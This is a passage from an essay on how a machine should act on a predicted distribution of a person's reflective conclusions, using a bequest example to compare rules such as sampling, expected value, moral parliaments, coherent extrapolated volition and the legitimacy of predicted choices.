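A first defence against steering is to fix the setup weights before anybody knows the question. An adviser who wants B then cannot switch to order 2 after discovering that it helps. But whoever fixes the weights may guess what kinds of questions will come up, and a general rule such as "present the arguments for caution first" could influence thousands of answers. The wording of the question is also part of the setup, and nobody can write it before knowing the question. The rule would have to specify who writes it; for example, several people with different interests could each write a version. Even honestly chosen weights do not make the mode less fragile. In the running example, the mode would still depend on whether order 1 happened to get more or less than 42% of the weight.

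Averaging over many setups limits how much anyone can change the result by controlling one of them. If there are 20 setups with equal weight, someone who can dictate the answer under one of them changes the probability of any conclusion by at most 0.05. If the machine samples, its chance of choosing a given conclusion changes by no more than that. If it uses the mode, only a lead above 0.10 is safe, because controlling one setup can take 0.05 from the leading conclusion and give it to a rival. A's lead of 0.04 could therefore still be overturned.

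The adviser may also be able to add setups. Suppose all setups have equal weight and the adviser adds ten new wordings of order 2 to the original two setups. Order 2 then has eleven twelfths of the weight, A falls from 0.42 to 0.27, and B leads with about 0.45. Limiting the total weight of each order would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide which setups count as variants of the same one. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the setups share, such as bias from a library that contains only one side's books.

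To guard against redrawing and badly timed draws, the random numbers should be ones that neither the predictor nor its users can foresee. In the running example, a number above 0.80 produces C, so someone who can see the coming numbers can wait for one above 0.80 before submitting the question. They could also rearrange the intervals assigned to the three conclusions so that the next number falls in the one they want. The users should therefore commit to the question, weights, categories and order of the intervals before anyone generates the number.

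Several organisations that distrust each other could generate the random number together. Each seals a number between 0 and 1 in an envelope. They then open the envelopes, add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If at least one of them chose its number at random and kept it secret, the result is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. However, the last organisation to open its envelope can work out the result beforehand and refuse to open it. If the others then start again, that organisation gets a second draw, which could raise the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.36. Unpredictable randomness also does not protect the choice of weights or categories, and it cannot help when the order alone determines the conclusion.

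A complete record of the draws would show if someone drew ten times and used only the last answer. It would be less effective if they asked ten slightly different questions, since each would be recorded as a first draw. The system could compute the random number from the text of the question, so that the same question always gets the same answer, but adding a comma would still produce a new draw. Somebody has to decide when two questions are the same in substance and allow only one draw for both.

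Private copies of the predictor are harder to deal with. An adviser with a copy could test thousands of wordings and submit the best one, and the official record would show only one question and one draw. Under sampling, if the official random number is unforeseeable, the adviser learns only the probability of each answer and gains no more than the choice of wording allows. If the official answer is instead the mode, the adviser can learn it in advance. Developers could restrict access to the predictor, but its owners could still test wordings in private.

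People also have to act on what a record shows. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied laboratory committees that voted on a known series of proposals. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour, but the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs were more likely than other members to return support they had received. People who depend on an adviser for other favours might be similarly reluctant to object to a suspicious series of draws, even if they doubted the authority of the resulting answer.

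For that reason, the record should let outsiders detect steering without relying on the people involved. It could include the answer distribution for each setup as well as the official output. An outsider who saw A at 0.60 under one order and 0.24 under the other would know how much the answer depended on the order and could check who chose the order.

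## Choosing an action from a full distribution

A published answer distribution makes steering easier to detect, but the machine that receives it still has to choose what to do with the money. For that, it needs an estimate of how good each available action would be if the person concluded A, B or C, which the predictor can also forecast. At the end of every predicted run, the person would score all the actions from 0 to 10, including the ones they advise against.

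Suppose that the machine can carry out any of the three plans for the bequest. It can also lend most of the money to the hospital at interest, with a right to call the loan back within a year. The scores, again invented, are as follows:

| Action | Under A (0.42) | Under B (0.38) | Under C (0.20) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's plan | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| B's plan | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.8 |
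| C's plan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Recallable loan | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |

An action's expected score is its average score over the three conclusions, weighted by their probabilities. A machine that follows the mode carries out A's plan, which has an expected score of 4.2. A machine that follows a sample carries out each plan as often as the person would recommend it, so its expected score is 0.42 × 4.2 + 0.38 × 3.8 + 0.20 × 2.0, or about 3.6. The loan has an expected score of 6.8, although the person would not rank it first in any run. Neither machine could choose the loan, because the mode and the sample include only what the person would recommend.

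Philosophers have studied similar choices under moral uncertainty, where someone is unsure which moral theory is right and gives each a *credence*, or degree of belief. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main rules for such cases. We can borrow these rules, but a share of runs is not a credence. If the person concludes A in 42% of runs, it does not follow that A has a 42% chance of being right.

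### Maximising the expected score

The most obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected score, as Christiano proposed in *Indirect decision theory*. This rule is called maximising expected choiceworthiness in the literature on moral uncertainty, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

This rule handles several of the mode's problems well. Splitting A into two wordings makes no difference, since 0.22 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 is still 4.2. The setup weights also matter much less. The loan's expected score is 7 minus the probability of C, which is 6.7 if all the weight is on order 2 and 6.9 if it is all on order 1, while none of the three plans ever exceeds 6.0. An adviser therefore couldn't change which action is chosen by choosing the order of the arguments. They could influence the choice by leaving the loan off the list of actions, because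 the choice between A's plan and B's plan would then depend on the weights again.

Comparing expected scores works only if the scores mean the same thing in every run. Suppose that a person who concludes C also comes to believe that the stakes are ten times as high, and scores the hospital wing at 100, the loan at 60 and the other plans at 0. The wing's expected score is now 20 and the loan's is 17.6, so the machine builds the wing because of a conclusion that the person reaches in one run out of five. The machine switches from the loan to the wing once the scores under C are more than seven times as large as before. If C had a probability of only 0.001, the scores would have to be about 1,750 times as large, but a person who has become convinced that everything is at stake might well give such scores.

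Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. Their example is a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect, is as bad as killing a human. This theory could dominate the decisions of someone who gives it hardly any credence. They also point out that there is no widely accepted method for comparing scores between theories, and that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible even in principle.

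Comparisons between runs of one person may be somewhat easier. At the end of each run, the designer could ask the person to compare the plans with something whose importance to them hardly changes from run to run, such as losing a month's salary. This fails if the reflection changes how much they care about the salary. A person who knows that the machine will average the scores also has a reason to exaggerate.

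Another remedy is to rescale the scores so that the best action always gets 10 and the worst gets 0. That removes the advantage of large numbers, but it makes the choice depend on actions that nobody wants. Suppose someone adds a fifth action, such as giving the money to a fraudulent charity. Under A it is no worse than the plans that already score 0, but under B and C it falls ten times as far below the best plan as those plans do. After rescaling, those plans rise from 0 to 9 under B and C. A's plan then has an expected score of 4.2 + 0.58 × 9, or about 9.4, and the loan has about 8.5. The machine switches from the loan to A's plan because of an action that comes last under every conclusion. Newberry and Ord mention work that favours a more refined method, equalising the variance of the scores, but they warn that rescaling can conflict with basic principles of rational choice in this way.

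### Whether values can be averaged like beliefs

A principle called Ideal Reflection gives one possible justification for averaging. Jesse Clifton states it in *Whose expected value?* (2025), which tries to make sense of how people in the effective altruism movement speak of "the" expected value of a project, as if it were an objective fact. Clifton imagines an ideal version of ourselves that has the same evidence as we do but reasons far better, over a vastly larger set of hypotheses. We do not know what this ideal agent would expect, but we can have expectations about it. Let X and Y be two unknown quantities, such as total welfare under two different projects. Write E for our own expectation and E* for the ideal agent's. Ideal Reflection requires that

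E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]].

We should expect more from the first project exactly when we expect that the ideal agent would expect more from it. This resembles the probability theorem that a perfectly rational person's present expectation equals the average of the expectations they might have after seeing new evidence. But here the evidence stays fixed and only the quality of the reasoning changes.

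The principle is attractive for beliefs about facts. Suppose we think our ideal self is equally likely to expect a hospital wing to treat 1,000 patients a year or 3,000. It seems reasonable to plan for 2,000. Both figures estimate the same number, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so their average is a sensible estimate of it.

Neither condition clearly holds when the person's runs differ about what matters. In a run that ends in A and a run that ends in C, the person may accept all the same facts about the hospital, the patients and the interest rate, and differ only on whether future beneficiaries count as much as present ones. Unless there is a moral truth that the person is trying to reach in both runs, an average of the scores does not estimate anything. It is a compromise, and has to be justified by prudence or by the aim of giving each conclusion due weight. But if the runs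 differ because of arithmetic or a disputed forecast, averaging works as well as it does for the number of patients. A designer who wants to average should therefore have the predictor report the reasons behind each conclusion and separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

Ideal Reflection treats E* as fixed but unknown, which is suitable when we are only ignorant of where reflection would end. If chance could lead reflection to different conclusions, there are several ideal selves, and the outer expectation depends on the setup weights. Clifton acknowledges a similar problem, citing Carlsmith's argument that there is probably no unique privileged process of reflection, and suggests that our own expectations may then become less determinate. This matters little in the bequest case, where the loan is the better choice at every weight. When different weights favour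 different actions, averaging only moves the disagreement to the choice of weights.

### Following the likeliest conclusion

The machine could avoid comparing scales by acting on the most probable conclusion alone. Newberry and Ord call the corresponding rule My Favourite Theory, and object that, like the mode, it depends on how finely one divides the options. Someone who is 10% sure of egoism and 90% sure of utilitarianism, but splits the 90% equally among ten variants, would have to follow egoism.

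A second version, My Favourite Option, picks the action that is most likely to be permissible. Variants of utilitarianism that recommend the same action then count together. Newberry and Ord illustrate the difference with a diner called Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view on which pigs count but clams do not, 10% to a view on which all animals count, and 20% to a plain ban on pork. Her favourite theory permits only the pie, but the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The curry is the only dish that isn't strongly objectionable on any view, and Newberry and Ord think she would probably choose it if she considered how much was at stake on each view.

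For the bequest, the choice under My Favourite Option depends on what counts as permissible. If only the best action under a conclusion is permissible, the machine chooses A's plan, which has a 0.42 probability of being permissible. If any action that scores at least 6 is permissible, it chooses the loan, which has a probability of 1. At a threshold of 7, the loan's probability falls to 0.80 but is still the highest. At 8, the machine chooses A's plan again.

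Following the most likely conclusion makes sense when there is no good compromise and the stakes are about equal under each conclusion. Without the loan, for example, A's plan has the highest expected score. This approach goes wrong when much more could be lost under a less likely conclusion, because a machine that looks only at probabilities would miss the difference in stakes.

### Bargaining between conclusions

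Newberry and Ord themselves propose a moral parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Under the voting method Newberry and Ord prefer, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so even a small group of delegates is worth bargaining with.

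In the bequest case, A would have 42 delegates, B 38 and C 20. If they fail to agree and everybody votes for their own plan, the A delegates have a 42% chance of a score of 10, so their expected score is 4.2. The B delegates can expect 3.8 and the C delegates 2.0. The loan scores 7 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so all the delegates gain by agreeing on it.

In this comparison, delegates use only the scores under their own conclusion. The C delegates compare a sure 6 with a 20% chance of 10. If the scores under C were ten times as large, they would compare 60 with a 20% chance of 100 and make the same choice. Fanatics therefore gain no extra influence from larger scores. Their probability determines how many delegates they have, and they must decide where to use them.

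The agreement has to bind the delegates, however. Once B and C have promised their votes to the loan, the A delegates would do better to vote for their own plan, because a 42% chance of 10 and a 58% chance of 7 is worth about 8.3, compared with a certain 7. The others also have an incentive to break the deal, and if everybody does, they are left with the original lottery. Newberry and Ord would also spare the person the risk of an unpopular winner by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, when the option with the most votes actually wins. The loan then wins with all 100 votes if the deal holds, but if it collapses, the machine carries out A's plan, just as if it had followed the mode.

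Much also depends on what happens if the delegates do not agree. If the money is already in an endowment and stays there by default, the A delegates get their 10 without a deal and have no reason to accept the loan. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the general point that bargains are sensitive to the balance of power, the timing and what happens if the parties do not agree.

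A lottery is a dangerous choice for that default. In a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing why. Suppose that 1% of the delegates sincerely want an outcome that is a hundred times as bad for everybody else as the best outcome is good. On the scale of the bequest, it would score −1,000. A 1% chance of it lowers the other delegates' expected score by 10 points, the full difference between their favourite plan and nothing, so they would give up everything to avoid the draw. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a lottery as the starting point. Few people have such wishes, but one run in a hundred might go badly wrong, and a parliament with this default would then make large concessions to that run's delegates. A harmless default, such as leaving the money in the bank,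 avoids this.

A compromise as good as the loan is easier to find when views want different things, and Forethought is fairly hopeful about such cases. If one group wants a pleasant human civilisation and another wants as much total welfare as possible, the first could have our galaxy and the second all the others, and both would get nearly everything they want. Some goods also serve two views at once, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Compromise is harder when views compete for the same thing. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought also thinks large gains from compromise are unlikely between views that always want more resources and each have one very particular best use for them. For the bequest, runs that end in "build the wing here" and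 "build it across the river" might leave less room for agreement than A and C do.

When no single action serves everybody, the machine might divide the money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. How well splitting works depends on how much good a partial share does. If the score rises with the square root of the share, so that the first pounds do the most good, a split of 42%, 38% and 20% gives scores of about 6.5, 6.2 and 4.5. The expected score is about 6.0, compared with 4.2 for funding A's plan alone. But if a plan needs all the money to do any good, as the hospital wing does, any smaller share is wasted.

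A parliament that meets separately for each decision can also miss trades between decisions. The delegates for A might have given way on a question they hardly cared about in return for getting their way on a later one they cared about a great deal. Newberry and Ord accept that separate decisions can produce a sequence that every theory ranks below another available one. Taking all the decisions together would solve this, but working out what the parliament would then agree on is far too complicated. Their parliament's preferences can also run in a circle, like those of the committees described earlier.

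### Acting only where conclusions agree

Under all of these rules, the machine chooses an action even when the conclusions conflict. A more cautious machine would act only where the conclusions agree. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward as the goal for a superintelligent machine.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* uses a person's *volition* to mean what they want in a deeper sense than what they ask for. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred's volition is box B. The machine *extrapolates* his volition by working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. It also considers how he would develop together with other people. It does this for all of humanity and acts where the results cohere.

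Yudkowsky called the variation that an answer distribution describes *spread*. It occurs where an extrapolated volition becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random". His example is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, which he says could come from quantum events, from facts that are settled but unknown, or from a calculation too long to carry out. The first source is chance and the second is ignorance. The third is also a kind of ignorance, but more facts about the person would not remove it, because the predictor already has the facts and lacks only the computing power to work out what follows from them.

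He distinguishes spread from *muddle*, which is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. The contrary person who always contradicts J is muddled. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Further thought can increase or reduce spread. Someone undecided about what kind of person to become may also be undecided about a million later choices, while someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

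Spread, muddle and distance all weaken the case for acting, but they weaken it more for some actions than for others. Yudkowsky wants the machine to "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand now. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anybody from destroying existing cheesecakes. He also considers how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one in 60%.

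Where spread is large, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way rather than guess. In 2004 Yudkowsky was not worried that different starting definitions might lead to different, equally stable results, as long as the result was a good place to live. A later remark of his, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is firmer about cases where one extrapolated human could end up in several stable states, or "attractors". The machine should then keep the satisfactory possibilities open and "not try to decide itself".

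In the bequest case, the person ranks a different plan first under each conclusion, so a machine that acts only on what the person ranks first in every run would do nothing. But under every conclusion, the person prefers the loan to the two plans they reject. A machine that looked for the action with the fewest serious objections would find the loan, because its lowest score is 6, while each of the three plans scores 0 under two of the conclusions.

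Giving every conclusion a veto quickly becomes unworkable, however. If there are 20 conclusions and each independently has a 10% chance of counting strongly against a given action, only about 12% of actions avoid a veto. Agreement may also become rarer as reflection continues. Forethought compares people who reflect with walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred. Much present agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. It may not last once people have enough of them and turn to what they want for its own sake.

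How much a machine loses by doing nothing depends on what happens in the meantime. If money left in the bank scores 3 under every conclusion, abstaining scores 1.2 points less than A's plan and 3.8 less than the loan. In a medical emergency, abstaining could be the worst action available under every conclusion. Before publishing, Yudkowsky came to worry that demanding wide agreement might create so much inertia that people could not correct the programmers' first attempt, and he stopped treating his rules about coherence as a fixed part of the starting design.

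In the later version of the proposal on Arbital's page, the machine should act only where people's wishes cohere, so it would protect people from extinction without interfering with their choice of pizza toppings. If no wishes cohere, the designers have probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate them. If two people want different juices and the machine can bring only one, it should look for a juice they both like, then for one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, and toss a coin over who gets their way.

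### Keeping options open

The loan does well partly because it is reversible. If the person's opinion becomes clearer within the year, the machine can recall the money and carry out whichever plan they favour. Forethought recommends something similar for civilisation as a whole in *How to Make the Future Better*, which discusses ways to delay events that could force humanity onto one trajectory, such as the rise of an autocracy after the arrival of highly capable AI.

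How much a delay is worth depends on where the spread comes from. If it comes from the predictor's ignorance, learning more about the person would eventually reveal which plan they would choose, and that plan scores 10. Waiting is then better than accepting the loan permanently, as long as the delay lowers the score by less than 3.2 points. If each month of delay subtracts one point, the machine can wait three months. But the running example involves no ignorance, so further study would leave the forecast unchanged. Waiting then helps only if the person uses the time to reflect and make up their mind.

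A machine instructed to wait whenever the leading conclusion has a probability below 60% would therefore never act on this bequest. To prevent that, its designers could set a deadline and decide in advance what the machine should do when it arrives.

Sometimes waiting makes it impossible to act on one of the conclusions. Suppose the hospital's contract with its builders lapses at the end of the month, the loan would be enough to prevent that, and the person needs two months to reflect. If the machine leaves the money in the bank, the wing will no longer be possible by the time the person decides. They can still have plan A or plan B, so the expected score of waiting is 0.42 × 10 + 0.38 × 10, or 8.0, minus the loss from the delay. Waiting may well score higher than the loan, but it gives up C entirely. In a parliament, the C delegates would prefer the lottery, which is worth 2.0 to them, to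 a delay that is worth nothing to them.

Even without a deadline, a preference for reversible actions favors some conclusions over others. The trustees can spend an endowment on a hospital wing next year, but they can't get the endowment back once the wing is built. A machine that always chose the more reversible of two plans would choose A's over C's, however probable C was, and could do so for decades even if nobody had concluded that an endowment was best. The designers can limit this bias by counting the harm of each year of delay under each conclusion, as they would for any other action.

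### Asking the person

If the person is available, the machine can show them the distribution, the reasons behind each conclusion and the scores, and ask what they want it to do. Suppose the person's choice settles the matter and their chosen plan scores 10. Asking is then better than the loan if the time and trouble involved take less than 3.2 points off the score. Asking is clearly worthwhile for a large bequest, but not for each of a thousand small purchases.

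The person who answers has not been through the reflection, though. Forethought doubts that people would accept everything their more reflective selves might recommend. Its example is someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, the buyer might no longer see any justification for putting their partner's interests above a stranger's, but few people who heard this would spend the money differently. An argument that would convince someone after a very long time may also have no effect on them in an afternoon. Forethought compares presenting such an argument to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. So the answer a person gives after an hour with a summary may be closer to their opinion before reflection than to A, B or C. Whether the machine should defer to that answer anyway depends on the person's authority to choose.

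The machine could instead have the predictor forecast how somebody would reply after reflecting and then seeing the distribution. This forecast will also have a spread, though not necessarily as wide as the original, and may depend on which conclusion the person sees first. Somebody who has concluded A, and then learns that they would have concluded something else in 58% of runs, has a reason to be less sure of A and to look again at an action that scores 7. If nine runs in ten then end in "make the loan", the machine has an answer to act on, but if the runs divide as before, repeating the question is unlikely to help.

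Arbital suggests a way to stop in a closely related case, where someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The machine could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If their request depends heavily on how one explains the circle to them, the machine should fall back on something simpler, such as giving them whichever topping they would pick from all three at once, or letting them choose for themselves and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

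## What gives a predicted conclusion its legitimacy

When a machine acts on a prediction of what people would choose, the result needs a justification that it would hardly need if they had chosen for themselves. Suppose the person with the bequest comes home from a long journey and finds that the machine has put the money into an endowment because the predictor returned A. They never reflected on the question and feel no attachment to A. Why should they accept the decision?

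The machine's owners could reply that the person would have concluded A anyway, that the person had authorised the predictor to settle the matter, or that the procedure was fair. Any of these can be true without the others. An acquaintance may correctly predict someone's conclusion without having any right to spend their money. An adviser may reach conclusions that the person who authorised them would never have reached. Two neighbours may toss a fair coin to settle the bequest, even though they have no right to decide it.

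Variation between runs most weakens the owners' claim about what the person would have concluded. If 99% of runs end in A, the claim that the person would have concluded A is close enough to true. In the running example, only 42% of runs end in A, so the owners can say only that A was the most likely of three conclusions. If the machine had drawn a sample and got C, they could say only that the person might have concluded C.

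### One person, several ideal selves

A version of this problem arises in theories of well-being. On a "full information" account, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the lives open to them. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, traces the appeal of this idea to our wish for a bird's-eye view of all the points of view we would have in those lives. She calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that it has the authority these accounts give it.

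In a review, Norlin (1995) summarises her two arguments, one of which is that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and a fully informed Advisor may care about other things. For example, suppose a person freely points out their friends' faults. The Advisor has to empathise with the friends to understand how this feels to them, but a person who lacks that empathy may not be moved by what the Advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

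She also argues that no such Advisor could exist. A person can compare two flavours of ice cream from a neutral position, because choosing between them doesn't change the person's tastes. A neutral position is harder to find between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, because it takes a different sort of person to appreciate each. An Advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either.

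Norlin does not think Rosati has shown that the Advisor is impossible, and he regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what it wanted for them. He also points out that her arguments apply only if the Advisor knows everything about the options. She might accept an account that limits the Advisor's knowledge to what the person is capable of knowing. Christiano's proposal is closer to this account, since somebody who has spent a few days with a computer and a friend is still recognisably the same person. But each improvement to the setup, such as more time or a better oracle, makes the reflecting person more like an Ideal Advisor, so their judgement may improve but carry less authority for the person it is meant to serve.

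Rosati objects that full information accounts identify a person with their current motives, and so cannot deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of this objection by counting a person's ideals among their motives. A stingy person who wishes to be generous would then have a reason to listen to a more generous version of themselves. That seems right, but it doesn't give a stingy person without that wish a reason to listen.

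Murphy (1999) compares Rosati's doubt with an objection to the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would agree to in an imaginary situation. Critics questioned whether an agreement between imaginary people can bind real people. A predicted conclusion has the same weakness, however accurate the prediction, because nobody has actually reached it.

Rosati doubts the authority of a single Advisor, while Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that each of us has many Advisors, who disagree. We idealise people's desires in order to correct mistakes, such as wanting to drink a glass of petrol because one thinks it is gin. But better information also creates desires. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it has some reason to try it. Once we include everything a person would want if they knew about it, they have many more good lives to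 choose from.

Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships, and cares very much about the environment. A fully informed Greenie might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also do well as an eco-terrorist, with a strong sense of purpose and close friendships with other terrorists. The conservationist and the terrorist would be appalled by each other, although both developed from the same desires. Greenie has no further point of view from which to judge between them.

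Horne objects to breaking the tie by choosing the ideal self most like Greenie as she is now. He argues that there are several ways to count how many of her values a self preserves, and that we idealise because her present desires may be mistaken. He also does not think any ideal self is more truly Greenie than the rest. Choosing the simplest or most elegant set of values does not work either. If those qualities are part of being ideal, all the ideal selves already have them, and if they are not, using them imposes an outside standard on Greenie.

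Horne gives his selves no probabilities. An answer distribution would supply them, but it would not settle which self Greenie should obey.

### A vote or a trustee

Horne considers two solutions. In the democratic one, the ideal selves vote on what the actual person should do. Counting only first choices ignores much of what the voters think, so he also considers the Borda count. With n options, each voter gives n − 1 points to their favourite, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero.

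The four actions from the bequest example show the difference. Here each conclusion has votes in proportion to its probability, and tied actions share their points:

| Action | First-choice votes | Average Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A's plan | 42% | 1.55 |
| B's plan | 38% | 1.45 |
| C's plan | 20% | 1.00 |
| Recallable loan | 0% | 2.00 |

The loan wins the Borda count because everybody ranks it second. This fits Horne's hunch that such votes would favour moderate options and keep Greenie out of terrorism. But each run in the table gets one vote, so whoever chose the setup weights also decided how many votes each conclusion gets. If A, B and C had one vote each instead, the first-choice vote would be a three-way tie.

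Horne suspects that voting theory could overcome the technical problems with holding a vote among a person's ideal selves. His main objection is that the result would mean little to that person. Hardly anyone could work out how their ideal selves would vote. Selves who agree on an action may also have inconsistent reasons for it, so someone who learns the result could reasonably feel no inclination to act on it. A predictor could calculate the result, but that would not give the person a reason they recognise as their own.

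He prefers a solution modeled on trusteeship, in which the person should do what one of their ideal selves would want, namely the one they would choose if they could survey them all. Like a trustee, the chosen self must serve the person's interests but need not follow their present wishes.

Horne argues that the actual self, with all its confusions, should make this choice because every candidate is already coherent and fully informed, so the standards of rationality favour none of them. Letting the person choose also keeps their own good from feeling alien to them. He thinks people already reason a little like this, for example when they turn down a high-powered job because they would not like the person they would have to become. He concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose, and accepts that Greenie might be thrilled to discover the terrorist in herself.

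This solution works only if the person would respond in a definite way when they survey the candidates. Horne acknowledges that otherwise the original problem would remain. It may well remain, because the choice could depend on order and chance, as people's answers did in the experiments described earlier. The person might choose the self that favours an endowment if they met that self first, but the self that favours the hospital if they met that one first. A predictor would then produce another distribution when asked which self the person would choose.

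Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, bases legitimacy on what the person actually chooses. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can see the whole world but is not much cleverer than he is, and he would readily take its advice. He becomes less confident in the ghost once he allows it to copy itself, alter its mind and found a civilisation. A version of him with a brain the size of a galaxy might want to fill the world with patterns of light whose value he cannot grasp, when he could have had a world of happy puppies. He cannot tell whether that self has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he doubts that the question always has an answer.

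Carlsmith therefore treats his ideal selves as advisers. A forecast of what he would choose or regret is one more piece of advice, and he still has to decide whom to listen to. His actual decision, like a predicted one, may depend on his mood or on which adviser he heard first. But it has an authority that an accurate forecast of the same decision would lack, because he has made it and can explain it, stand by it or take it back.

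His essay also suggests why chance need not discredit a conclusion that someone has reached for themselves. People grow attached to the town and family they grow up in, and would have grown attached to others, but we do not usually call that brainwashing. Someone who has reflected and concluded A can keep to it after learning that they might easily have concluded B, because they know the reasons that persuaded them. The traveller who comes home to an endowment is more like someone told they would have loved a town they have never visited.

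### Idealising in small steps

A comment under Carlsmith's essay, probably by Christiano, offers a partial answer to these difficulties. The commenter mentions having written earlier about something like the ghost civilisation. Carlsmith, in reply, calls that text "your 2012 post", which matches the year of Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity.

The commenter agrees that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of goodness, but defends it as a useful rule of thumb. We may be unable to pick the right ideal self directly, but we can take "baby steps", with the self at each step endorsing the next. People who are busy fending off disasters or fighting one another could begin by imagining themselves free of those pressures. That version could judge better than they can what to improve next, so they would not have to decide today whether to trust a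 brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version to defer to.

A chain of approvals can still end in a conclusion that the first person in it would reject. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of changing something that person would have refused to give up. Over 20 independent steps, the chance of avoiding every such change is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The chain can also branch. The person with the bequest might approve equally of starting with a week of reading economics or a week on a hospital ward. If approved steps then lead from the reading to an endowment and from the ward to the hospital wing, the method gives no basis for choosing between the two conclusions.

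By the comment's own account, the method loses its value quickly once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems and are left with hard questions about which idealisations are best. Even the simple early steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and different steps may strengthen different ones.

Small steps would be more useful if the person actually approved each one. Each evening, the machine could show them what they would probably think after another day of reflection, with the reasons, and predict a further day only if they agreed. This would be too slow for most questions, but a decision about a large bequest could justify the time.

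### What a person authorises

Real approval gives the owners a better answer to the returning traveller, if the traveller approved the right thing. Approving a procedure does not mean approving everything it could produce. Two friends who toss a coin to decide who drives home can accept the result because either of them could drive. If the friend chosen by the toss turns out to be drunk, nobody is obliged to get into the car with them.

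Authorising a random generator also covers only the results that the person was willing to accept when they authorised it. They can check both results of a coin toss in advance, but they can't check every result of a generator that can return any file of up to a gigabyte. Those results may include the disastrous D, with its probability of 0.001. Nobody could reasonably say that a person who authorised the predictor had agreed to D.

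People can still authorise a class of results without seeing each one. A person could allow the machine to carry out plans A, B or C, or to make a loan, and require it to come back before doing anything else. These limits exclude some ideas the person would have welcomed. That loss seems acceptable, because without the limits the authorisation would cover things they had never imagined.

They also need to know what kind of output they are authorising. Someone told that the machine "will do what you would conclude after careful reflection" will naturally assume there is only one such conclusion. If the machine draws one of several possible conclusions, they have not agreed to that. A proper explanation would cover how much their conclusions are likely to vary, whether the machine uses a sample, the mode or the full distribution, and who chooses the setups.

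If people can overrule the machine whenever they dislike a result, it will end up following their unreflective opinions, but if they can never overrule it, they are permanently bound by a decision made in a single afternoon. Carlsmith raises the related doubt that letting people's views on how to idealise them settle the matter may give those views too much authority over their views about what is at stake. For example, someone may believe in long reflection in general and still be certain that they do not want to spend their money on a hospital wing. A reasonable compromise is to let people cancel any action that the machine cannot undo, after they have read the reasons for it.

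### Drawing an answer

If the person has authorised nothing in particular, the owners must rely on the fairness of the procedure. Lotteries have a good claim to be fair in some circumstances. When two patients have equal need of one kidney, a draw respects both claims by giving each patient the same chance. It also prevents the person in charge from choosing for bad reasons, such as favouring a friend.

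The argument about equal claims may not extend to conclusions. If the machine draws conclusion A, conclusion B has no claim that goes unmet. The people who would have used the hospital wing do lose something, but their claim comes from their illness and would be no stronger if the person reached C in 40% of runs instead of 20%. Drawing with the probabilities of the answer distribution therefore matches how the person's reflection tends to go, but this does not by itself make the draw fair to the people it affects.

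The argument about bad reasons carries over better, at least if nobody can foresee the random number. But a draw excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, so it makes sense only when no good reasons are left. In the bequest example one is left, because the loan is acceptable under all three conclusions.

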